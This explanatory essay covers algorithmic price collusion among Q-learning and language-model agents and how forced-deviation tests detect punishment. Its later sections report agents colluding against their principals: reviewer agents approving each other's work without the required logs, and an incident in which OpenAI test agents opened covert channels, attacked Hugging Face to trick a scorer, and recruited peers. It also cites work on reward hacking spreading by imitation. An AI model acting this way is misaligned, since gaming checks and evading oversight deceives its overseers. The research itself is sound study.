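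The programs also cooperated differently from people, who mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Programs that always played the same partner often learned *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round. It punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. A player that defects gains 50 minus the reward, then loses the reward minus 25 in the next round. With a reward of 40, this punishment deters defection when δ is at least 2/3, but with a reward of 32 it doesn't deter defection at any δ.

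Another common strategy, *win-shift, lose-shift*, cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. In the two-price game, two shops using it would alternate between High and Low and average 8 a day, above the competitive 6. But a shop that always posted Low against a rival using this strategy would alternate between earning 15 and 6, averaging 10.5. Since undercutting is more profitable, nothing enforces the average of 8.

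Kasberger and colleagues trace the strategy to how the programs' estimates change. While both programs keep defecting, their estimates for defection may fall below their estimates for cooperation at about the same time. Both then try cooperating, and the reward they earn reinforces it, which is another case of learning in step. The strategy became less common when the programs experimented a great deal, but it did not disappear.

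When the researchers repeatedly re-paired programs within groups of ten, instead of training the same two together, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Training in fixed pairs therefore partly explains why grim trigger was absent from earlier experiments, and agents that trade with changing counterparts may learn quite different threats.

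### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues study what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

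Stations that adopt such software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To estimate the software's effect, the researchers therefore used brand-level adoption decisions, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station. Adoption raised margins only where a station had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but they rose if both did, by 28 per cent in the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted.

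The software evidently affected competition, since better demand forecasting should also have helped stations without nearby rivals. The delay is consistent with programs gradually learning to support high prices. But we cannot tell from margins whether rivals would have responded to a price cut in a way that made it unprofitable. Margins could also have risen only when both stations used the software because the two programs learned in step, or because the software simply responded quickly to a rival's price, as in Brown and MacKay's model.

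Nobody outside the companies could examine the programs or force one of them to cut its price. Stations do cut prices on their own, but a fall in costs or demand may explain both the first cut and the rival's response. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain suspected pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of their market, where they could force one program to cut its price and see whether the other punished it.

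## Whether language-model agents punish one another

A Q-learning program starts from random prices and may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to punish a rival. An agent built on a language model could do so within a few rounds, because the model's training text already includes accounts of price wars, cartels and tit-for-tat. The agent could also write about punishment without ever carrying it out.

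In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play two-player, two-action games for a fixed number of rounds against other models, simple human-like strategies and people. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma but worse in games that require coordination, such as Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to meet but prefer different places.

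The preprint, also titled *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), reports prisoner's dilemma games among OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also reports that GPT-4 never again cooperated with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. In the two-price game, an opponent facing this response would earn 15 once and then 2 a day, so defecting would lose it money on any day but the last.

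The scripted defection works as a forced-deviation test, and GPT-4 responded as grim trigger would. But the opponent kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting was also the most profitable reply, and the test can't show whether GPT-4 was punishing the opponent or exploiting it. Akata and colleagues could also change GPT-4's behaviour by telling it more about its opponent, or by having it think about the other player before it chose.

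Other models may be more forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports on three models that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at different rates. Overall, the models cooperated more than people do, but their strategies differed even with the same game and prompt.

### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues put pairs of language-model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning programs. The table compares the agents' average prices and profits over the last 50 of 300 rounds with competitive and monopoly levels.

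| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, similar prompt that prefers earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses only profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-4 set higher prices with the prompt that stresses only profit than in either of its rows in the table. Its prices were sometimes above the monopoly price, and it earned close to the monopoly profit.

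To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the plans the agents wrote for themselves each round. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then restarted the runs from early rounds, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erasing its other notes. Across 3,024 trials, this raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the next price by almost the same amount.

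What an agent writes can affect the price it sets, although erasing the other notes may account for part of the change. But an agent can expect a punishment that its rival would never carry out. The researchers compared only the price the agent set in that round and did not force a price cut to see how the rival would respond, so their results do not show whether the rival would punish one.

Fish and colleagues looked for evidence of actual retaliation by measuring how each agent's price followed its rival's previous price during ordinary play. A rival's price that was lower by 1 was associated with a price lower by 0.10 in the next round under the profit prompt, and lower by 0.02 under the undercutting prompt. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments.

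Ordinary competition could produce the same pattern. Tran and Yu calculate that in this market, a seller that cares only about its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit a rival cuts. They ran the same analysis on agents built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and told to consider only the current round. These agents had no reason to punish anyone, but they still lowered their prices by 0.21 per unit.

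### A price cut in a copy of the market

The response to a forced price cut is harder to interpret with language models than with Q-learning programs whose random experiments are switched off. A model's answers are partly random, so its price might have fallen without the forced cut. Tran and Yu deal with this by copying the whole market, including the agents' histories and notes, and forcing a cut in only one of the copies.

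Suppose the researchers run two copies of a market in which both sellers charge 1.81, and in one copy they make a seller charge 1.63 for a single round. Both copies use the same random seeds, so the model should give the same answers in each until the cut changes its input. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy with the cut and 1.81 in the other, the cut caused the difference. The rival has matched the full cut of 0.18, so its response is 1 per unit of the cut.

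When the researchers ran two copies without any deviation, models on their own server gave the same answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. The copies agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls on OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them towards showing punishment.

Tran and Yu classify a seller's response to a rival's price cut as punishment if it is larger than a seller concerned only with current profit would make, and if the rival's cut is unprofitable. They first checked that this test detects known punishers. Q-learning programs answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money. When Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was prompted to punish price cuts, it lowered its own price by 1.72 for each unit of a rival's cut,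 and the rival's cuts again lost money.

They also tested *placebos*, agents that cannot be colluding, such as a seller that cares only about the current round. These were useful in the trading game, where two traders know an asset's value and choose how much to order. Large orders move the price against both traders, so colluding traders would order less than competing ones.

Q-learning traders cut their trading 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When the researchers forced one of them to trade more, it earned more and its rival did not respond. Traders that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less. The programs had learned to avoid large orders because random losses led them to undervalue those orders.

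### What a model learns from its training partner

Tran and Yu then trained small language models to set prices. Their main method runs a group of sessions with the same random events and reinforces choices that earn more than the group's average. The table shows the results of pairing the trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a copy of itself. The middle columns describe the first run of each kind, with gains and losses in units of one round's competitive profit.

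| Trained against | Price against its copy | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Result for the deviator | Runs that enforced high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copies | Near competitive | 0.00 | No clear gain or loss | None |
| Tit-for-tat | Twice its cost | 0.00 | Gains 0.39 | 0 of 3 |
| A cheater | Twice its cost | 1.00 | Loses 0.18 | 4 of 9 |

Playing against tit-for-tat, the model learned that undercutting does not pay, so it kept its price high. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the model did not learn to retaliate against a price cut. Two copies of the model both avoid undercutting, but either could undercut the other without being punished.

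The cheater cut its price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the rounds. It would stop cutting for ten rounds if the model started a price war by setting a price well below both the competitive level and the cheater's own price. The model never learned to do this and instead learned to match the cheater's price, which is tit-for-tat.

When paired with copies of themselves, the model trained against tit-for-tat and the one trained against the cheater both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Nobody could have told from the prices that only the pair trained against the cheater would have punished a price cut.

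The second pair's enforcement was weak. A seller that cut its price by 20 per cent lost money, but one that cut by up to 5 per cent gained, even though its rival matched the cut. With a cost of 1, both sellers charged 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price. Each earned 0.333 a round at that price, by the demand formula given earlier. If one cut its price to 1.90 and the other matched it, each would earn 0.337, so matching a small cut does not punish the seller that made it.

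Four of the nine runs enforced high prices, two of them only narrowly. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. With so few runs, the true proportion that would enforce high prices could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

The model did not learn to start a price war, although a war early in a session would have earned it more than matching did. This kind of training can only reinforce choices that the model sometimes makes, and each run tried a war 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to the cheater. To match a cut, the model only had to copy a number from its prompt, but the price for a war was not in the prompt. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the war in 49 of 50 runs with about 30 times as much experience as the language model, but in only one of 50 with the same amount.

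During training, Tran and Yu also forced the model to respond to one in ten cheats by starting a price war. The model then learned to do this in all four runs, but in three of them, copies of the model did so only in situations like those where they had been forced to. At the price the copies settled on, they matched a price cut only once, so a 10 per cent cut was still profitable.

The trained models had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and none was trained for more than a few hundred steps. Larger models or longer training might produce stronger threats, but size alone may not be enough, because untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters also started price wars in at most 1.5 per cent of their responses to the cheater.

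### Models that have only a prompt

Most companies will probably prompt an existing model instead of training their own. Tran and Yu tested nine models this way in the pricing game, and only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It was set to reason at length and given prompts and notes like those that Fish and colleagues used. When a rival cut its price by 10 per cent, the model lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, while a seller concerned only with current profit would have lowered it by 0.37. When instructed to consider only the current round, the model no longer responded this way. The rival's gains varied too much to show whether the cut was profitable, so the finding of punishment is based on the size of the model's response.

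Qwen3-32B also responded to price cuts by lowering its own price more than ordinary competition would explain. A version told to ignore the future did the same, so the response was probably a habit rather than a way of protecting later profits.

GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of Tran and Yu's eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. In Fish and colleagues' longer runs, the same model set prices well above the competitive level. Its tendency to match price cuts may help explain those high prices, but the forced cuts took place in different sessions, and in most of those, prices were not high to begin with.

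The models' statements were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and the open models in up to 16 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. A model may mention a price war because texts about pricing often do, and the reasons it gives may not determine its price.

### High prices that depend on the set-up

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports how far agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, priced above the competitive level. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit priced 22 per cent above it. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one of them had a short-term goal instead, and to about zero when both did. It was 7 per cent when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices. With three agents told to maximise long-run profit, the figure rose to 36 per cent, but it was 11 per cent with four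 and 3 per cent with five.

The theory of punishment predicts most of this, since impatient sellers are harder to deter and sellers cannot respond to price cuts they cannot see. But a prompt about short-term profit might lead a model to undercut for other reasons. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 a milder instruction to prefer earlier profit, its prices stayed almost unchanged and its plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

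The study measures collusion by whether prices settle and how high they are, not by how a rival responds to a forced price cut. It argues that the harm to customers comes from high prices, and that outcomes are the only practical measure because nobody can see how a language model reaches its decisions. It is right about the harm, but the second claim seems too pessimistic. Researchers can run a forced-deviation test without knowing how the model decides, by making one agent cut its price and watching what its rival does next. They do need a market they can copy or simulate, which may be difficult for agents already in use.

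How the owner connects the model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where every customer buys from the cheapest. Agents that chose a price every round, using the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the model instead saw only a summary of its own past profits and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds.

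A program that reconsiders its prices only every 25 rounds is also poor at punishing undercutting. Suppose both shops in the two-price game follow grim trigger but can change their prices only every 25 days. An undercutter then earns 15 a day for 25 days before its rival responds. To deter undercutting, δ²⁵ must be at least 5/9, so δ must be at least 0.977, compared with 0.56 when prices can change daily.

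Bichler and colleagues mostly compare prices and profits, which do not show whether other agents would have punished a forced price cut. In some of their mixed markets, one agent sets a high price and the other regularly undercuts it to win customers. Both prices can stay above cost even though the undercutting is profitable.

Luo and colleagues used a broader test than a single forced price cut. For each pretrained pricing policy, they calculated the most profitable reply, which accounts for every possible deviation. The most profitable reply to some Q-learning policies was to keep prices high, yet the researchers found no evidence of credible threats between the pretrained policies. Both results can be true because a program can deter price cuts with a response that a player free to reconsider would not carry out. Tit-for-tat does this in the two-price game when δ is above 5/8.

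The language-model agents' behavior depended heavily on the history they started with. Agents whose earlier games had been more collusive tended to keep prices high or raise them again, even after a rival had exploited them. This shows that collusion can recover from a deviation, but not that the deviation was unprofitable.

### Markets with different models

In the experiments so far, both sellers usually ran the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market and varied which models they ran. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, set to the least reasoning it allowed. Each of the eleven combinations had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

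Lee recorded how often a seller lowered its price after a rival had newly undercut it by at least a cent, but did not force any price cuts. The second column of the table shows average profit when all four sellers ran the same model, on the scale from 0 per cent (competition) to 100 per cent (monopoly). The other columns combine all the markets in which the model appeared.

| Model | Profit among copies | Lowered price after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Lowered price after an undercut, rounds 31–200 |
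|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 23% | 30% |

The two models with the highest profits were the least likely to respond to an undercut once the market had settled. One would expect the opposite if punishment were keeping their prices high. However, many of these undercuts may have been small, and the models might have responded more strongly to a large forced cut.

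Inertia explains some of the high prices better than deterrence does. All the Gemini agents opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 runs among copies they stayed there, far above the monopoly price. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Each seller earned about 0.03 a round at that price, according to the demand formula, and a seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned 0.49. Even if all three rivals had matched the cut in the next round, each of the four sellers would have earned 0.20, about six times as much as before.

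In most runs, GPT-5 nano's prices drifted well above the monopoly level, so customers paid more while the sellers earned less. Its negative figure therefore does not mean that it competed hard. Lee's results on mentions of price wars also differ from those of Fish and colleagues, whose GPT-4 agents mentioned price wars more often with the prompt that led to higher prices. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek mentioned them most, in 53 per cent of its notes, but its copies charged much less than Claude's or Gemini's.

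Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Average profit was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together reached 92 per cent, higher than either model reached with copies of itself. Markets with one agent of each model averaged 2 per cent. This was the only mixture that clearly earned less than its models did separately, and that result depends on the statistical test used.

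GPT-5 nano made markets unstable. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs that included it and in 102 of the 120 that did not. Its agents kept moving a little towards their rivals' prices, the rivals responded, and prices kept changing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports a similar problem when a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program, with prices staying only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level.

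In mixed markets, the model that charges more may earn less. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's profit was 87 per cent of the way to the monopoly level, and Gemini's was 59 per cent. Gemini rarely responded to DeepSeek's lower price, so the gap lasted. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. An enforced cartel would have made that undercutting unprofitable.

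### Agents that can send messages

All these agents influenced each other only through their actions. Agents that can also talk could agree on a price, threaten each other or call off a punishment, so we can learn little about silent agents from experiments with talking ones. Tran and Yu cite a study by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) in which language-model agents that could talk to one another coordinated in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which models used other means of communication to collude.

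Communication did not lead to punishment in Tran and Yu's own test. They let Qwen3-8B agents in the trading game send one message per round. Between 79 and 84 per cent of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat. When the researchers forced one trader to deviate, the other did not respond.

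## Coordination among agents against their own user

Agents can also collude against the person they work for. In economics, the *principal* is the person who delegates a task and decides how to reward it. For software agents, this may be the user who writes the prompt or the developer who chooses the training reward. Unlike a shop's customers, who can't change the game, a principal sets the agents' payoffs and may unintentionally reward collusion.

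### Side deals

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole studied an organisation in which a principal hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker's task is easier than the worker claims, and can hide this evidence but not invent it. If the evidence would cost the worker 8, the worker would pay the supervisor up to 8 to hide it, so the principal has to offer the supervisor at least 8 to produce it. In Tirole's model, the principal can do no better than to set rewards that make such deals not worthwhile, although this makes supervision more expensive.

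Two software agents usually can't pay each other, but they can trade approvals if each reviews the other's work.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Regulating Trade Among Agents* (1990), asked whether a principal should prevent *side contracts*, deals that agents make with each other. Their answer depends partly on whether the agents can see each other's effort. If they can, side contracts let them hold each other to working hard, and the principal may gain. If they can't, they can still agree to share their pay, which leaves each with less reason to work. Side contracts also weaken any scheme that pays agents for outperforming each other, because the agents can agree not to compete.

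Both papers assume that agents keep their side deals. No court would enforce an agreement to cheat an employer, but in a repeated game the agents may be able to enforce it themselves.

### A contest that rewards idleness

Suppose a user gives two agents the same job every day and awards a prize of 10 to the one that does it better, or 5 each if they tie. Working reduces an agent's payoff by 2. The payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's first.

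| | Other works | Other idles |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |
| **Agent idles** | 0, 8 | 5, 5 |

In a single round, working is each agent's dominant strategy, so the user gets two attempts at the job. But both agents would be better off if neither worked, since they would still share the prize. The user would then pay 10 and get no work in return.

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which working hard is the deviation. An agent that works while the other idles earns 8 that day instead of 5. The other can punish it by working every day from then on, which leaves each with 3 a day. By the grim-trigger formula, this threat deters work when δ is at least (8 − 5)/(8 − 3), or 0.6. No punishment can be harsher, because an agent can always earn at least 3 a day by working, so below 0.6 no threat can keep both agents idle every day.

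A larger prize makes the agents' pact harder to sustain because it increases the reward for breaking it. With a prize of *P*, the agents can sustain the pact only if their discount factor δ is at least 1 − 4/*P*. At δ = 0.9, the user would have to offer more than 40 to break up the pact, even though effort costs each agent only 2.

Idleness alone would not prove that the agents punish each other for working, since two copies that always act alike would learn to idle without any threat. The user could run a forced-deviation test by making one agent work for a day and checking whether the other punishes it.

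### A bonus that makes agents police each other

The user can benefit from the same kind of threat by changing what it pays for. Suppose the two agents now share one task, which succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 0.5 if one works and 0.2 if neither does. The user sees only whether the task succeeds and pays each agent a bonus *B* if it does. Each agent can see whether the other works, and working still costs an agent 2.

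In a single round, an agent whose partner works earns *B* − 2 by working and 0.5*B* by idling, so the bonus has to be at least 4. In a repeated game, the agents can respond to idleness by idling for ever. Working is then at least as good when

*B* − 2 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.5*B* + δ × 0.2*B*,

which means that *B* must be at least 2/(0.5 + 0.3δ). At δ = 0.9 this is about 2.60. An agent that idles at that bonus gains 0.70 on the first day and loses about 0.08 on every later day, which is just enough to deter it. The user's total payment for a successful task falls from 8 to about 5.19.

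The threat is credible because an agent that worked while its partner idled would lose 0.70 a day. This time the agents bear the cost of enforcement. Each now earns 0.60 a day after the cost of its effort, compared with 2 when the bonus was 4.

Yeon-Koo Che and Seung-Weon Yoo found in *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (2001) that when agents work together repeatedly, rewarding them jointly can be better for the principal than making them compete. Competing agents have a reason to punish each other for working, because one agent's effort hurts the other. A joint bonus gives them a reason to punish idleness instead, since each agent then loses when the other is idle.

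The cheaper bonus is risky, though, because idling every day is also an equilibrium. If the agents expect each other to idle, the task succeeds only one day in five. Even with the single-round bonus of 4, idling is still a best reply to an idle partner. The user would have to pay about 6.67 to make working the better choice whatever the partner does.

### Agents that approve each other's work

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang tested a setup similar to the coder and the reviewer in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two language-model agents play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as checking code or searching a database. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

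The rules allow an agent to accept the other's work only if it has received the other's complete log, a record of everything that agent did with its tools. The messages can hold about 1,000 characters in total, but the logs averaged 5,289, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Rejecting is therefore the only verdict that follows the rules. But whenever either agent's verdict matches whether the work was correct, both agents earn 10 points.

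Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that this happened at least once in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models. Rzeczpospolita adds that 66 per cent of all episodes were collusive and describes three ways in which collusion began. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 per cent of runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically accepted first and the other followed once it saw the reward. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion without discussing it.

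Luo, Fu and colleagues explain why an agent benefits from accepting the other agent's work. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting is better whenever *p* is above one half. In their runs, the work was correct in 87 per cent of cases. Adding the points from both verdicts gives each agent's average reward.

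| | Other accepts | Other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
| **Agent rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

Accepting earns an agent 7.4 points more than rejecting, whatever the other agent does, so neither gains by breaking the pact and punishment isn't needed to sustain it. An agent that cared only about the current episode would still accept, and one that rejected its partner's work as a punishment would lose as much as its partner.

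The agents at first follow the rule and reject. After hearing that their verdict was wrong, they gradually persuade themselves to relax the rule in the private notes they write after each episode. Of 100 agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3.6 in the original study's published records, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 64 per cent of the time after such a note and 11 per cent after any other note.

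Reward can't fully explain the collusion. Rzeczpospolita reports that when Shi and colleagues rewarded agents simply for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero, although a reward maximiser would have accepted every time. These agents may have needed to believe that accepting was the accurate verdict, and rewarding them for accepting regardless may have made that harder.

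### Training one agent to refuse

Luo, Fu and colleagues first considered fining an agent for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, before any fine. If the agents doing the work are 87 per cent accurate, the fine has to exceed about 11 before rejecting their work becomes the better choice. At 95 per cent, it has to exceed 36. The required fine rises because approving work without checking is more tempting when the agents are more reliable.

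The PROVE training method instead rewards agents for basing their verdicts on evidence. An agent earns 1 for a correct verdict based on the complete log and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it loses 1 for accepting and gets 0 for rejecting, whether or not the work was correct. The training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, because training them only to review had made them worse at solving tasks.

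After Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, was trained on 192 interactions of six episodes each, the share of collusive episodes on ten new task sequences fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. The agents' success at their own tasks barely changed. When the log could not be sent, the share of verdicts that accepted faulty work fell from 10.5 to 0.5 per cent, and users would probably care about this figure most.

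The trained model had not learned to reject everything. In a version of the game where logs could be sent, it accepted 92 per cent of the time after receiving one, the same rate as before training. A third of all its verdicts in that version were acceptances without a complete, word-for-word log, though in most of those cases it had received nearly all of the log or a reformatted copy.

One comparison comes close to a forced-deviation test. The researchers paired a trained agent, which almost always rejected, with an untrained one. The untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent when its partner was also untrained, a difference that could easily be chance. It could have retaliated and did not, but the trained agent rejected from the start, so the two never had an understanding for the trained agent to break.

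### Collusion without a reward

*Sticky Collusion*, whose pilot experiments on pricing appeared earlier, tests what happens once such an understanding exists. It uses a shorter version of the same game with code-checking tasks. The experimenter saved each pair's history after both agents accepted for the second time, then resumed play from that point with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few episodes, based on 15 histories for each model.

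| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to continue it. Once the rewards ended, a partner had none left to take away, so the threat of lower future rewards cannot explain why the agents kept colluding.

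With the penalty, an agent that accepted the other agent's work would earn 10 points and lose 10, even if the work were always correct. Rejecting the work would also earn nothing, and it was the better choice if the work was sometimes faulty. Most pairs still kept accepting, perhaps because the rewarded episodes in their memory outweighed a few penalties they had to interpret for themselves.

The experimenter also replaced one agent with a copy that had no memory of the earlier episodes. After the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted without the log, but the remaining GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini agents still accepted without it in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of their verdicts, respectively. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents about their new partner made no difference.

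The GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted the newcomer's work less often than they had accepted their old partners' work. *Sticky Collusion* interprets this as the newcomer drawing its partner back towards the rule. No rewards were at stake, so rejecting the newcomer's work would not have punished it, though the drop might look like retaliation because the newcomer kept rejecting theirs.

When the rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of newcomers. The experienced agent was already accepting and did not need to pressure the newcomer. The pair colluded as soon as the newcomer learned from its own rewards to accept too.

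Once the experimenter allowed complete logs to be sent, the agents read them and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had learned to ignore a rule that was impossible to follow, but they still checked the evidence when they could get it.

### Plans that agents do not carry out

These experiments define collusion by its result. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does so more formally. In its tests, a group of agents chooses actions to achieve a common goal, such as assigning software tasks or transferring hospital patients. A subgroup colludes if its choices make the group's result worse, by at least a set amount, than it would have been without collusion.

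Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and found that most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude without being asked to. Agents also often planned in their messages to collude but then did not act on those plans. The researchers call this "collusion on paper".

The agents talk first and then act, with no later round in which to punish a partner that breaks its promise, so a plan should fail if either agent would rather abandon it. But plans could also fail because the agents coordinated poorly or because the plans were impossible to carry out. Adding later rounds and making one agent break a plan would show whether enforcement matters.

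### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested large numbers of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of which were mistakenly impossible to complete. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it.

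The agents were cooperating against the wishes of their principal, OpenAI. They were not competing for a prize, and a trick that worked for one could help them all. But some agent had to run experiments that might ruin its own chance of passing. In a repeated game, players can use punishment to stop each other from leaving such risks to someone else.

The agents that took these risks had little to fear from punishment. Recruiter agents looked for others that had almost used up their computing budget. Those agents had little future left, so the theory predicts that threats would influence them least. One recruiter told an agent that it had nothing to lose, because the agent's score was already spoiled, and that it could save hundreds of others. The message ended with "please honor commit". The recruiter applied strong pressure, but it appealed to a promise and made no threat.

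Other agents set up scripts to report on the scoring program after the agents had submitted their answers and shut down, so they could not benefit from the information themselves. The agent that had suggested the idea removed its own script minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too high. The others could hardly have punished it, since it was about to shut down.

The agents also developed rules for shared files and equipment. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan. These rules sometimes worked. In one case, an agent that wanted to replace another agent's missing file announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded its own copy. The owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

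Agents also broke the rules. One noticed that many others were ignoring a hold but decided to keep respecting it. Another found its files changed despite its hold, and planned to restore them and post a veto. Restoring the files would remove whatever the violator had gained, which could discourage some violations, but nothing in the plan would leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

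A few agents made their help conditional. One offered to keep a second agent's modified files in place if the second did the same for it, and the second agreed. Either could have stopped if its partner stopped, as in tit-for-tat, but METR does not describe either one breaking the agreement, so it is unclear whether the other would have stopped in response.

On the last day of the period METR investigated, agents began signing messages cryptographically after one had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The agents used the signatures to show who had authorised a plan or a hold, although reliable identification would also make it easier to punish offenders. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

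METR suggests that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher also pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Both explanations fit the last-minute experiments better than fear of punishment does.

Imitation, which needs no enforcement, may also have played a part. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which agents often copied a cheat after merely seeing it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of agents still used it.

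Evidence from the incident cannot rule out threats among the agents, because nobody made one of them refuse to help and measured how the others responded. The investigators also had to rely heavily on other AI agents to read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they often found this work unreliable.

### Agents that report cheating

Agents can also try to enforce the user's rules on one another. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which they posted on 3 September 2026, according to tbreak. They gave 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents had a shared library and a public message board, and could message each other.

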